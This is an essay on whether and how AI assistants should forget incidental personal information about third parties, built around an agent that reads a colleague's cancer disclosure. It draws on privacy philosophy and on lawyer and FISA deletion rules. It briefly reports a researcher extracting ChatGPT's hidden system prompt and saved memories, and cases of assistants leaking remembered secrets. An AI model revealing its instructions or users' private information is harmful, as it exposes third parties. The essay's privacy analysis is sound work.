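# When an AI assistant should deliberately forget what it has seen

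## What does it mean for an AI assistant to remember and to forget?

An AI assistant is a system that answers questions and acts for a user. It is built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. People call an assistant an agent when it carries out tasks with tools such as a mail search or a web browser. Since 2024 the best-known assistants have kept notes on their users from one conversation to the next, and many can now read a user's mailbox, files or screen. As a result, they hold a lot of information about their users, and some about people who have never used them. This raises the questions of what an assistant should discard, who may decide, and whether the discarding works. The answers depend on what "remembering" and "forgetting" mean here, and both words cover several different things.

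Suppose Ruth asks an agent to find an unpaid invoice from a printing firm in her work mailbox. The agent searches for "printing", opens several messages and finds the invoice. One of the other messages it opens is from her colleague Daniel, with the subject "Re: printing costs". After two lines about paper, Daniel tells Ruth that he has cancer, that his treatment starts in March and that nobody else in the office knows. The search was reasonable, and Ruth has every right to read her own mail, but a copy of Daniel's news is now in a system he never used.

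### From the mailbox into the context window

AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection authority, explains that a language model has no memory of its own and that developers have to add one as a separate component. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, Loomba and Leong (2026) distinguish three things called memory: what a model learned in training, what it has in front of it during the current interaction, and what the application around it keeps for later. Telling an assistant something almost never changes the model. Even within one conversation, the application sends the earlier messages, or a summary of them, with each new one. So Daniel's news can affect a later answer only if software keeps a copy and gives it back to the model, or if someone trains a model on it.

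The first copy is in the context window, the text a model can read at one time. When the agent opens Daniel's message, the mail tool returns the text and the application adds it to the window, where it stays for the rest of the task unless software removes it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that replaces the oldest tool results with a placeholder once the text passes a threshold, by default 100,000 tokens (word fragments used to measure the length of text). A short task like Ruth's, with only a handful of emails, would not reach that threshold. In a long task, the feature would hide Daniel's message from the model, but the application on the user's side would still have the full history.

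It would also leave the agent's own remarks in place. In *Context engineering*, a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, He (2026) points out that this kind of clearing removes what the tool returned but leaves the assistant's reasoning. If the agent wrote "Daniel's message is about his cancer treatment, no invoice here", that sentence remains after the message is cleared. It is a derived record, which is something the system made from what it saw.

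When a task runs long enough to fill the window, many systems use compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that the model writes a summary, which replaces the older turns. Whether Daniel's news survives depends on whether the model treats it as relevant to the rest of the task. The default instructions for one version of the feature call for user preferences, "domain-specific details", and anything that would prevent repeated work. A line recording that the agent had already checked Daniel's message, and why it was no use, would fit those instructions well. Compaction is lossy by design, but the default instructions select information by usefulness, not sensitivity. Developers can write their own instructions telling the model to leave out personal news.

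### How a stored note comes back

Everything described so far belongs to a single task, but saved memory, the short notes about a user that an assistant stores and reads again later, carries information beyond it. Anthropic's software can warn the model that clearing is near, so that the model can first copy important material into memory files, which it can create, change and delete itself. In Anthropic's consumer products, according to *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, chat and the agent product Cowork share one memory when Cowork runs in the cloud, so something that comes up in an agent's task can turn up in a later chat.

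The best evidence on what such notes contain comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had requested their data under European law and donated it to research. ChatGPT writes its notes by calling an internal tool named "bio", and the study traced each call to the user message that triggered it. It found 2,050 notes, from 65 of the 80 people. In conversations that produced any notes, roughly one message in eleven produced one. Only 4% of the notes followed an explicit request to remember or forget something. The study detected requests by looking for words like "remember" and "store", so it may have missed some that users phrased differently, though hardly enough to change the finding that few notes followed an explicit request.

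Health information appeared in the notes of 35% of participants, even though OpenAI's stated policy was not to save sensitive details unless the user asked. The figure is rough, because a language model did the labelling and agreed with human annotators about 74% of the time on a sample. Even so, the policy evidently did not always stop the system from saving health information.

When an AI assistant uses a saved note, it reads the note as text. In Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger got ChatGPT to print its system prompt, the normally hidden text that an application places ahead of a conversation. The prompt included the saved notes as a plain dated list, with entries such as "The user lives in Seattle". Suppose an assistant saved "Ruth's colleague Daniel has cancer", and a month later Ruth opens a new conversation to draft a holiday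 rota. The software puts the note ahead of her question, and the model reads both together, with no memory of Daniel beyond what the note says.

Chat-history memory works differently: it draws on earlier conversations by summarising or searching them, without relying on a list of separate notes. In the 2025 version of ChatGPT, Rehberger found a profile of the user, written as numbered observations, and a list of about 40 recent conversations. That list held the messages the user had typed and none of the assistant's replies. Daniel's email, which arrived through a tool, would have stayed out of the list unless Ruth typed something about it. (A model that prints its own instructions can make things up, and Rehberger caught it doing so, but the structure was the same on two accounts.)

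In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Willison (2025), a software developer, describes asking ChatGPT to dress a dog in a pelican costume. The picture came back with a sign nobody had requested, reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where Willison lives. ChatGPT explained that Willison had mentioned the town before. The sign was harmless, but the same use of memory could put Daniel's illness into the rota, or into a reference that Ruth writes for him.

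OpenAI has since rebuilt the feature. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that goes through many past conversations and writes a running account of the user, even if nobody says "remember this". OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists content from connected apps, including Gmail, among the sources memory can use. Daniel therefore can't rely now on the accidental protection he would have had in 2025, when the list of recent chats held only typed messages.

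Claude can also search old conversations when a user refers to them, and the search appears as a visible step, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. With search, Daniel's news stays in an old transcript until a closely related question retrieves it, whereas a standing summary can reduce it to one sentence and give the model that sentence in conversations that have nothing to do with him. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* similarly argues that memory deserves separate study even though the provider already has the chat, because a memory is persistent, structured and reused.

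### Copies outside the conversation

Some copies exist for reasons other than helping the assistant answer. One example is a search index, which stores text so that software can find passages quickly. OpenAI says that connecting a Google app such as Gmail to ChatGPT does not automatically create a personal index. Workplace products can differ. OpenAI also offers companies "sync apps", which index material in advance once an administrator authorises it. If such an index covers a source that holds Daniel's message, the index contained the message before Ruth asked for anything.

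The provider also keeps logs, which AEPD calls "shadow memory". Operators need them to trace faults and attacks. AEPD worries that a model serving many tasks collects the text of all of them in one place, including details about people unconnected to any of the tasks. Backups add more copies, and OpenAI reserves the right in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* to keep material longer where security or legal obligations require it.

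Outside tools are easier to overlook. AEPD treats every call to an internet service as a partial output of the system, which the user may never see. If Ruth's agent sends all the messages it opened to an external service that picks out amounts and due dates, that service's operator also receives Daniel's news.

The last place Daniel's message could end up is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It can reach them only if the provider trains on the conversation, which depends on the account and its settings. On its consumer plans, Anthropic may keep de-identified chats for training for up to five years if the user allows it. A single email may well leave no recoverable trace in a model, but nobody can look it up there and delete it like a row in a database.

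| Where the message may sit | Who can read it | How long it usually lasts | Can the model change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The model, the application's operator, and Ruth if the application shows the agent's steps | Until the task ends or software clears it | It adds text; other software usually does the removing |
| Summary of a full window | The same people | As long as the task or conversation continues | Yes, the model writes it |
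| Saved memory | Ruth in her settings, the model in later conversations | Until someone deletes it | Yes, through a tool |
| Chat-history memory | The model; Ruth sees her old chats and an incomplete summary | Chats last until deletion; the summary keeps changing | Only through the process that rewrites the summary |
| Search index | People whose permissions cover the original | The workplace's retention period | No |
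| Logs and backups | Staff whom the provider authorises | Often about 30 days after deletion at OpenAI, with exceptions | No |
| Outside tools | The tool's operator | Whatever the operator's terms allow | Only if the tool accepts a request to delete |
| Model weights | Nobody directly, though a user might draw something out | As long as the model is in use | No |

### Shared and incidental material

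Ruth chose to tell the assistant the name of the printing firm, but neither she nor Daniel chose to tell it about his cancer. The name is shared material, which a user gives to an assistant on purpose. The diagnosis is incidental material, which an agent comes across while doing a task that does not need it.

This difference is in how the information arrived, which has little bearing on how sensitive it is. Ruth might tell the assistant about her own illness because she wants help planning around the treatment, and a saved note would then help her. Most of what an agent comes across in a mailbox is dull. Ruth agreed to give the assistant access to the whole mailbox when she connected it, but she can hardly have had each of several thousand messages in mind. Daniel did not agree to anything. He is a third person, someone whose information the assistant holds although he is not its user.

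The line can also move. If Ruth reads the agent's report and types "How do I support a colleague through chemotherapy?", she has chosen to share part of what Daniel told her. An assistant that keeps a note of her question is acting on something she said, though it is still Daniel's secret.

Current products mostly decide what to remember by subject. Anthropic says Claude by default does not save topics "like your health", but it also expects Claude to remember the people in a user's work and life. The wording doesn't make it obvious which rule would apply to a colleague's health. OpenAI comes a little closer to deciding by where information came from, since it stops some connected sources and some calls to apps from producing new memories.

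### Five things called forgetting

Suppose Ruth wants the assistant to forget what it saw. At least five things could count as forgetting, and they differ in who may still find out about Daniel.

Never looking at a message is the most thorough option, because it leaves no copy to delete later. The agent could have opened only messages with an attachment, though it would then have missed any bill that a supplier typed into the body of an email. Unopened messages stay in the mailbox, where the deputy who covers Ruth's mail when she is away can still read them.

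Non-retention means using information for the current task and storing none of it afterwards. The agent reads Daniel's message and finds it irrelevant, and every copy disappears when the task ends. But others may see the message while the task runs. If Ruth is sharing her screen in a meeting and the application shows each message as the agent opens it, a coworker can learn of the diagnosis.

With suppression, the assistant stops using or mentioning the information, but the information is still stored. For example, OpenAI says that ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references and leaves the original source in place. Pausing Claude's memory is a broader form of suppression, since the notes remain but Claude neither reads them nor adds to them. Ruth would get no more unwelcome reminders while she drafts the rota. But administrators on Claude's workplace plans can export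 memory entries, so one of them could still read about Daniel in the exported file.

Erasure removes the information, and the records derived from it, so that nobody can recover them. Deleting a chat is not enough, because a note saved from it can remain; OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advises users to delete both. Even a complete erasure removes only the copies that the provider controls. The external invoice service received Daniel's message along with the rest, and its operator still has it.

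Expiry deletes a copy after a set time. ChatGPT's temporary chats are a mixture, since they create no memories but, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. A safety reviewer could read about the diagnosis on the tenth day, but normally not on the fortieth. Expiry is easy to confuse with updating, which changes a memory but keeps it. OpenAI's background process turns "You're going to Singapore in July" into "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. A similar update would change a note that Daniel starts treatment in March to say that he started treatment in March, and the assistant would still have his secret.

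## Why might an assistant have a duty to forget?

Suppose Ruth's assistant saves a note that Daniel has cancer, but nobody ever reads it and Daniel never learns it exists. Philosophers and legal scholars have offered several reasons to think that someone may still have wronged him, though this is not obvious. Most of them wrote before AI assistants had memories, and some of their arguments fit the mailbox case much better than others.

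### Saving a note as a flow of information

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) proposed judging privacy by whether information moves according to the norms of the setting it came from, rather than by the usual division into secret and public facts. A patient loses no privacy by telling a doctor about an illness, but does lose some if the doctor tells the patient's employer the same fact.

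In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) lists five parameters that a full description of a flow must specify: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the "transmission principle", meaning the condition on which the information passes. The condition might be that the subject consents, that the recipient keeps a confidence, or that a law requires disclosure. Daniel's news goes through three flows before it becomes a saved note:

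| | Daniel writes to Ruth | The agent looks for the invoice | The assistant saves a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Daniel | Ruth, by opening her mailbox to the agent | The agent, from its finished task |
| Recipient | Ruth, as a trusted colleague | The assistant, as a search tool | The assistant, as a helper with whatever Ruth does next |
| Subject | Daniel | Daniel | Daniel |
| Type | His diagnosis and treatment date | The same, by accident | His diagnosis |
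| Condition | In confidence | For this search | None, until someone deletes it |

The middle flow is debatable. Daniel wanted nobody else in the office to know, and he probably didn't think about software. But Nissenbaum rejects any presumption against the flow of information, so a program that reads Ruth's mail for her does not automatically breach Daniel's privacy.

Saving the note is harder to defend. The subject and the type of information stay the same, but the condition changes from "for this search" to "for good". Nissenbaum makes a similar comparison with court records. Moving them from paper in a courthouse to a website can matter even though every page was already public. The recipient changes too, because Nissenbaum identifies recipients by the role in which they act. When Ruth later asks for help with a reference for Daniel, the software passes his diagnosis to an assistant that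 is now helping to describe his work. Something shared in confidence between colleagues has then become part of an assessment of one of them, which can happen even if only Ruth ever sees the draft.

Treating one assistant in two roles as two recipients is reasonable, but it stretches Nissenbaum's theory. She defines a flow as information passing from one party to another, and a note that stays on the same company's servers arguably passes to nobody. Her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged adding a sixth parameter, use. By 2019 Nissenbaum was increasingly persuaded, because a company can acquire data by buying the firm that holds it, even where the two firms could not lawfully have shared it. Adding use makes Daniel's case easy, because the agent received his news for one use and the note makes it available for any other.

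A flow of information that breaks a norm may still be justified, since established norms can be bad and new flows can be useful. Nissenbaum therefore weighs the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, so confidentiality serves medicine as well as the patient. Likewise, if people learn that whatever they write to Ruth may end up in her assistant's notes, some will stop telling her when they need help. The note might help Ruth plan around Daniel's absences, but she already knows about them and can tell the assistant herself if she wants its help.

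Diamantis argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that this sort of weighing is loose enough to favour whoever can afford the better lawyers, because a company can usually find some purpose that a flow serves. The criticism concerns what would happen if courts adopted the theory, and Diamantis allows that every rival theory may be worse. But the looseness also matters outside court. A provider could say that remembering things is the whole purpose of a personal assistant, when the provider had a large part in deciding that purpose. The five parameters are therefore better for showing what changed when the assistant saved the note than for proving that the change was wrong.

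### When remembering becomes the default

In *Useful Void*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger (2007) examines what happens to people when records stop fading. He observes that for most of history people forgot by default, because remembering took effort. Cheap storage reversed this, and keeping every photograph now takes less time than choosing which ones to throw away.

The book that followed, *Delete* (2009), opens with two people who suffered from the change. VPM's *Excerpt* (2009) reproduces this first chapter. A university refused to let Stacy Snyder qualify as a teacher because of an online photo captioned "drunken pirate". Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist in his late sixties, tried to enter the United States in 2006. A border guard searched for his name and found a 2001 article that mentioned his taking LSD in the 1960s, and Feldmar lost the right to enter. Blanchette, an information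 scholar who reviewed the book, finds two harms in its argument. The first is that people censor themselves because institutions have power over them through records that individuals don't hold. The second is that when an old event stays vivid over time, it is harder to judge someone as they are now.

The argument about time still applies to Daniel, even though he confided in only one person, while Snyder and Feldmar had both published the material that hurt them. Suppose that two years later he is well and wants to lead a project, and Ruth has mostly stopped thinking of him as ill. If the note is still there, the model reads the same words it would have read the day after the search.

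Mayer-Schönberger proposes giving files an expiry date. As described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Should Information Have an Expiration Date?*, the computer would ask for a date whenever someone saved a file, let them change it later, and delete the file on that date. Blanchette quotes his book's explanation that the main point is to make people think about the value of forgetting. In *Delete*, a review of the book, Parsons agrees that we should delete far more but thinks that using legislation to build forgetting into every data format and operating system is badly wrong as a technical solution.

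Assistants raise another problem for the proposal because the prompt only works if a person is doing the saving. Assistants save most of their notes without being asked, so Ruth would never be prompted to choose a date. A provider could set dates automatically, which would protect Daniel two years from now but would not affect next month's holiday rota.

Blanchette also doubts the premise that digital memory is perfect, since drives fail and file formats go out of use. This doubt applies even more to an assistant's notes, because they are a model's paraphrase of what it read. Dodge and Kitchin's *'Outlines of a world coming into existence'* (2007) discusses "life-logs", proposed devices that would record everything a person does. It distinguishes thin memory, which holds bare facts, from thick memory, which carries their context and emotional meaning. The note "Ruth's colleague Daniel has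 cancer" is a thin memory. It leaves out that Daniel told Ruth in confidence, which should determine how anyone uses the information.

Dodge and Kitchin want designers to build forgetting into life-logging devices from the start. They take six forms of human forgetting from the psychologist Daniel Schacter. Three involve loss: memories fade, we fail to take things in because we are distracted, and we sometimes can't recall what we know. The other three involve error, as when we attach a memory to the wrong source, absorb a suggestion, or rewrite the past to match our habits. A life-log designed this way might blur the details of an old journey, or record that its wearer had coffee at Starbucks when it was at Caffè Nero. If everyone knows that a log is fallible, it is less useful for policing its wearer.

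The two groups would have very different effects in an assistant. Fading would suit Daniel well, because "has cancer" could become "was ill in the spring" and then disappear. Deliberate error would be terrible, because an assistant that attached the diagnosis to the wrong colleague would protect Daniel by spreading a false rumour about someone else. Dodge and Kitchin were thinking mainly of a record that people consult about their own past, where naming the wrong café does little damage. An assistant's errors can do more damage because people act on what it tells them about others.

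### Can we owe it to someone to forget?

So far the harm has depended on what happens after the assistant saves the note, but Basu (2022), in *The Importance of Forgetting*, offers an argument that might apply even to a note nobody reads. If your mother believes you have wasted your degree, you can have a complaint against the belief itself, even if she never voices it. Basu calls this doxastic wronging, from the Greek word for belief. Other people's stories about us are part of our identity, so people can also wrong us by holding on to a story that no longer fits.

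Basu's account is about people, and a line of text on a server isn't obviously a belief. But the interest behind the account, in controlling how we present ourselves to others, applies to assistants too. Daniel decided that Ruth would know about his illness and the rest of the office would not. He loses some of that control once software uses the diagnosis in documents about him.

Basu argues that we have a prima facie duty to forget what we learned through a violation of someone's privacy, though weightier considerations, such as the public's interest in exposing misconduct, can defeat it. In one of Basu's cases, you search for a job candidate's latest article and find intimate pictures that a former partner has leaked. You did nothing wrong, but you should forget them. Ruth's agent also stumbled on something private, but Daniel sent his email to the owner of the mailbox and nobody leaked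 it, so the duty doesn't strictly apply. Basu's discussion of "civic inattention", a term from the sociologist Erving Goffman, fits her case better. Basu holds that if we see people when they clearly didn't want us to, we ought to let it go.

Basu distinguishes no-trace forgetting, which destroys a memory, from siloing, which keeps it out of our thinking. These correspond roughly to erasure and suppression. In a third kind, archival forgetting, something stays in storage but fades from use. Basu asks whether you know what is on the 137th page of your email. A person has effectively forgotten a message there, but an agent that searches by keyword can find it as easily as one on the first page. Archival forgetting used to protect Daniel without anyone's effort, and he loses most of that protection when Ruth connects an assistant.

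Basu argues that a duty to forget requires only indirect control over memory, and points to experiments in which people who were told to forget a list of words managed to do so. This answers the usual objection that nobody can have a duty to forget because nobody can forget at will. The makers of an assistant have less of an excuse than a person does, because their software can delete a note on command, even if tracking down everything derived from it is harder.

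Ruth, on the other hand, should remember. Margalit argues in *The Ethics of Memory* that our "thick" relations, with family, friends and neighbours, depend on shared memories. The Hoover Institution's review of the book describes an Israeli colonel who offended the public by admitting he had forgotten a soldier's name, because the lapse suggested that he didn't care. If Ruth forgot and asked Daniel in April why he looked so tired, he would have reason to be hurt. But her duty comes from her relation to him, and the assistant has no such relation. Between strangers, whose relations are "thin", Margalit mostly limits the duty to remembering gross crimes and their victims. If Ruth wants a reminder in March to ask how Daniel is, she can request one, and someone who knows him will then have decided that he wouldn't mind.

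### Is discretion enough?

We normally expect a good friend to keep a confidence, not to forget it. Perhaps a trustworthy assistant could do the same. It might even help Daniel by steering Ruth away from late meetings on his treatment days without telling her why. On this view, companies should make their assistants discreet, and deletion is a clumsy substitute because it removes useful information along with the risk.

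Basu partly accepts the point, agreeing that there might be no duty to forget something if we could remember it without letting it affect us, but adds that we would then be treating it as forgotten. Perfect discretion would be a form of siloing. So the disagreement is largely about whether siloing can keep a memory from affecting us.

A note can get out even if the assistant behaves well. Someone who breaks into the provider's systems can read it, and a lawyer can obtain it with a court order. In 2007, Dodge and Kitchin asked whether courts could seize life-logs and what would happen if someone stole one. The provider can also change hands, as in Nissenbaum's example of the company takeover, and the new owner may have different plans for the data.

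The longer an assistant stores a note, the more likely the note is to reach someone who shouldn't see it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 1% each year. Over ten years it is nearly 10%, while over an hour-long task it is about one in a million.

The assistant's discretion can also fail. In *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, Mireshghallah describes a live demonstration in which OpenAI had ChatGPT organise a Secret Santa. The model wrote an email that told everyone what all the gifts were and asked them to keep the gifts a surprise. Mireshghallah also reports a test with invented user profiles, in which leakage from memory rose from zero to 20% over 50 queries. Newer models may do better, but an assistant that keeps a note permanently has to handle it correctly every time a related subject comes up.

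A secret's influence on later advice is the hardest failure to notice. Suppose Ruth asks who should lead a project that runs from April to September. The assistant reads the note about Daniel's illness along with her question and recommends someone other than Daniel, giving plausible reasons about experience. It has revealed nothing, so it has been discreet in the ordinary sense, but Daniel may have lost the role because of his illness. The helpful scheduling in the objection also depends on quietly using the secret, and there would be little point in keeping the note if the assistant never used it.

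Deleting the note reduces the risk of exposure but doesn't remove it, because the original email is still in Ruth's mailbox, where thieves and courts can also reach it. Deletion helps most when the assistant's provider is a different company from the one that runs the mailbox. It also stops the note from influencing what the assistant writes, and the email has no such influence if nobody opens it. But a strict silo could prevent that influence too, for instance a memory that the software loads only when Ruth asks about Daniel's health. The case for erasing the note therefore rests on the risk of exposure that the note adds, weighed against the benefit of keeping it. In Daniel's case that benefit is close to nothing, but when the benefit is large, the same reasoning can favour keeping the information.

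### The case for remembering

The benefit of keeping records is often large. In *Total Recall* (2009), which Blanchette reviewed alongside *Delete*, the computer engineers Gordon Bell and Jim Gemmell predicted that people would soon record almost everything they did and be better off for it. Bell had tried this at Microsoft Research through MyLifeBits, a project to digitise a whole life. He and Gemmell expected new employees to learn from their predecessors' files, and doctors to work from detailed records instead of a patient's vague account. They also imagined digital likenesses through which descendants could get to know the dead.

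Everyday examples make a more convincing case for memory. A user with a penicillin allergy wants the assistant to remember the allergy, and a user who is losing their memory may need it to remember almost everything. Memory also spares people from explaining a disability or a bereavement in every new conversation. Nearly all of these benefits come from information about the user, which the user would usually be glad to share deliberately.

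Some people also need records about others. An employee might tell an assistant each time a manager makes a threatening remark. The manager, a third person like Daniel, would prefer the assistant to forget. But the firm keeps its own files, so if the employee's assistant forgets, the imbalance of power that worries Mayer-Schönberger gets worse. Basu allows that a duty to know, especially about past injustice, sometimes outweighs the duty to forget. Even Daniel could come to want a record. If the firm dismissed him, he might need to show that someone there knew he was ill, though his own email would be far better evidence than an assistant's paraphrase.

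Bell answers the fear of surveillance by saying that millions of individuals, rather than one central authority, would control the recording equipment. That may have been a fair description of a hard drive in someone's study, but it fits poorly with assistants whose notes are stored on the servers of a few large providers. Individual control also never did much to protect the other people in the recordings.

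### Whose duty is it?

A duty to forget could fall on the model, the company that runs it, or the user. When a note is about to be written, the model may be the only party that has processed both Daniel's message and the instructions about what to save, and it can decline to write the note. But it can't access the logs and backups, nobody can hold it accountable, and people dispute whether it can have duties at all. It is therefore safer to interpret "the model should forget" as a claim about what its developer should make it do.

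Ruth has the clearest personal obligation, because Daniel trusted her. She chose to connect her mailbox and could have thought about whose letters were in it. But she didn't ask for the note and may not know about it, so it would be unfair to leave it to her to protect Daniel.

That leaves most of the duty with the company. It decides whether the assistant saves things without being asked, what the instructions say about other people, and how long the copies last. It also profits from a memory that keeps users coming back. Basu similarly argues that individuals can improve their own habits of forgetting but can't by themselves change internet systems that make everything permanent and easy to find. If Ruth comes across the note, she should delete it, but the company needs to have put it somewhere she would look.

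## How do people in positions of trust handle secrets they come across by accident?

A company deciding what its assistant should do with Daniel's message can draw on precedents. Lawyers sometimes receive the other side's confidential papers, intelligence agencies collect messages from people they are not investigating, and geneticists looking for one disease find signs of another. All three have written rules for this, and the rules differ a lot, partly because the secrets belong to different people. The rules don't mention AI assistants, so they apply only by analogy.

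### A document that reaches the wrong lawyer

Suppose Ruth's firm refuses to pay the printing firm's invoice and the dispute goes to a US court. The printing firm has to hand over its documents about the job. By mistake, its lawyer includes a confidential memo admitting that the bill is too high.

The American Bar Association's *Rule 4.4 Respect for Rights of Third Persons* is a model for the rules that states adopt. It requires a lawyer who receives a document about a client's case, and knows or should know that it was sent by mistake, to promptly notify the sender. The New York City Bar Association (2023) reads New York's version as imposing no other restriction on the recipient. This rule doesn't stop Ruth's lawyer from reading the whole memo, though other law may forbid using it.

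The rule is this weak because Ruth's lawyer works for Ruth's firm, and the memo could win the case. According to the comments in Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.4 Respect for Rights of Third Persons*, notice lets the sender take protective measures. The comments also say that if no other law requires the lawyer to return the document or delete it unread, whether to do so is a matter of professional judgment. A lawyer who quietly destroyed the memo out of courtesy might fail the client. Ruth's agent is in a similar position because it works for Ruth but holds something that matters mostly to Daniel.

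Some states require more. Under the State Bar of California's *Rule 4.4 Duties Concerning Inadvertently Transmitted Writings* (2018), the lawyer may read only enough to see that the document is privileged, meaning legally protected as a confidential exchange between lawyer and client, or that it is protected work prepared for the case. Arizona's rule, as *4.4:300 Receipt of Inadvertently Transmitted Documents* explains, also requires the lawyer to leave things as they are for a reasonable time so that the sender can act. Under California's rule, the lawyer has to read some of the memo to find out that it is time to stop, and any rule about incidental material will have the same problem. Ruth's agent could not have identified what Daniel's email contained without reading past the two lines about paper.

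If the case is in federal court, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(5)(B) applies once the printing firm's lawyer learns of the mistake. The firm can notify Ruth's lawyer that it claims privilege and explain why. Ruth's lawyer must then promptly return, sequester or destroy the memo and every copy, and can't use or disclose it until the claim is resolved. If Ruth's lawyer has already sent the memo to an expert witness, they must take reasonable steps to get it back. Ruth's lawyer may also give the memo to the judge under seal and ask for a ruling. The firm must preserve its own copy in the meantime.

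To sequester the memo is to lock it away so that nobody works with it. This middle course exists partly because the claim of privilege may be wrong, and if Ruth's lawyer had to destroy the memo, only the other side would still have the document in dispute. But if the lawyer could go on using it, a later ruling for the printing firm would come too late. The committee that drafted the rule gave another reason in 2006. The recipient may already have worked the information into confidential notes for the trial, and returning those notes would reveal the recipient's own strategy. Such notes are derived records, like the agent's remark that Daniel's message is about his treatment and contains no invoice.

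Sequestering is therefore a temporary kind of suppression, used while there is a real question about who is entitled to the material and a judge can answer it. Nobody disputes whether Ruth's assistant is entitled to a permanent note about Daniel's cancer, so this reason for keeping a locked copy mostly doesn't apply to Daniel's case.

### Messages that an intelligence agency did not mean to collect

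Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Agencies also collect the messages of Americans who write to those foreigners, which officials call incidental collection. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), but existing court orders remain in force until they expire. The Brennan Center (2026), a policy institute that wants tighter limits on the surveillance, expects the orders to last until March 2027.

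The Act requires "minimisation procedures", which limit what agencies may keep, use and share. *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) sets out detailed ones, which the agency has since revised. Suppose the NSA is watching an arms dealer abroad, and his cousin in Ohio writes to tell him she has cancer. NSA staff must destroy her message as soon as they can practicably identify it as clearly irrelevant to the purpose of the collection. The rule also covers Americans who are only mentioned in a message, so it would protect the cousin if somebody else had written about her illness. This makes it one of the few existing rules that protect someone in Daniel's position. It gives little protection to foreigners, whose messages the agency handles under other laws and policies.

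But the duty to destroy depends on someone recognising what the message is. If no analyst ever opens it, the NSA can generally keep it for five years after the end of the yearly authorisation under which it was collected, so the cousin's news could stay in the database for nearly six years.

The rules are stricter for messages that turn out to be entirely between people in the United States. Staff must destroy these promptly on recognition, unless the agency's director decides in writing, message by message, to keep one. The director can do so only if the NSA had properly targeted the sender or recipient, and only on one of four grounds:

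- The message contains significant foreign intelligence.
- It contains evidence of a crime. The NSA can then normally keep it for up to six months, while law enforcement decides whether it needs the original.
- It helps the government understand a weakness in the security of its own systems.
- It concerns an imminent threat of serious harm to life or property. The NSA can keep and share it only as far as is reasonably necessary to counter the threat.

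A protected message therefore stays protected even when an exception applies. The six-month limit on keeping records about crime is an especially useful model because it gives someone else time to decide whether a record matters without letting the finder keep it indefinitely.

The procedures also cover reports based on the collected messages. A report that draws on an American's messages must normally replace the person's name with a generic term, unless the recipient needs the name for official duties and a listed reason applies. If officials make a final decision that the NSA should not have targeted an account, the agency has 30 days to destroy what it collected and to revise or recall the reports that used it. It must tell recipients of a recalled report to stop using it.

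### How the deletion rules failed

The FBI has similar rules. *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises this surveillance, describes a large failure to follow them. An error in a November 2020 software update apparently stopped one system from automatically deleting emails and chats without attachments. The FBI wrongly kept 72,391,011 items collected under several parts of the Act. Staff opened 130,514 items after the system should have deleted them, and the FBI sent out information from the wrongly kept material 193 times. By December 2024 it had purged all but 380 items, which it was holding for litigation or until it finished recalling reports.

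A smaller fault in an FBI system involved messages that an automatic alert had marked as empty. The deletion software could treat any marked message as one that staff had reviewed, which allowed the FBI to keep it longer. Some of the messages weren't empty. The FBI doesn't know how many it kept too long, because it can't tell which marks came from automatic alerts. The court thought the harm was probably slight, since these messages contained so little. But an assistant could make the same mistake if it labels a message "personal, ignore" and another part of the software treats any label as a reason to keep the message.

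Other failures involved people searching material they should have left alone. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2018) found that the FBI's search and minimisation rules, as staff applied them, violated both the Act and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, testified that the FBI had run baseless searches for the messages of protesters, journalists and members of Congress. From 2018 to 2024, the law required the FBI to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages in certain criminal investigations. According to Goitein, the FBI never did so when the rule applied.

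The FBI's record has since improved. In the audits the court summarised in 2025, 171 of 19,364 searches (0.9%) broke the standard, compared with about 4.2% in audits it summarised a year earlier. In one field division the rate was still 11.6%. The court approved the procedures anyway, but kept several requirements for further reports.

We know about these failures largely because the court makes the agencies report them, but this kind of checking has gaps too. In March 2026 a judge on the court raised concerns about the filtering tools agencies use to sort the data, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The privacy group EPIC sued on 24 November 2026 to obtain the judge's opinion. Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that staff at the federal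 privacy board concluded that recent reforms have improved compliance. But the board, which normally has five members, issued the staff's report without a quorum.

### When the finder ought to speak up

In medicine, discarding an accidental finding can be the wrong response. Suppose a laboratory reads a woman's genome to explain her seizures and finds a harmful variant of the BRCA1 gene, which greatly raises her risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Nobody asked about cancer, but she could have extra screening or preventive surgery if she knew. She might die if the laboratory deleted the result without telling her.

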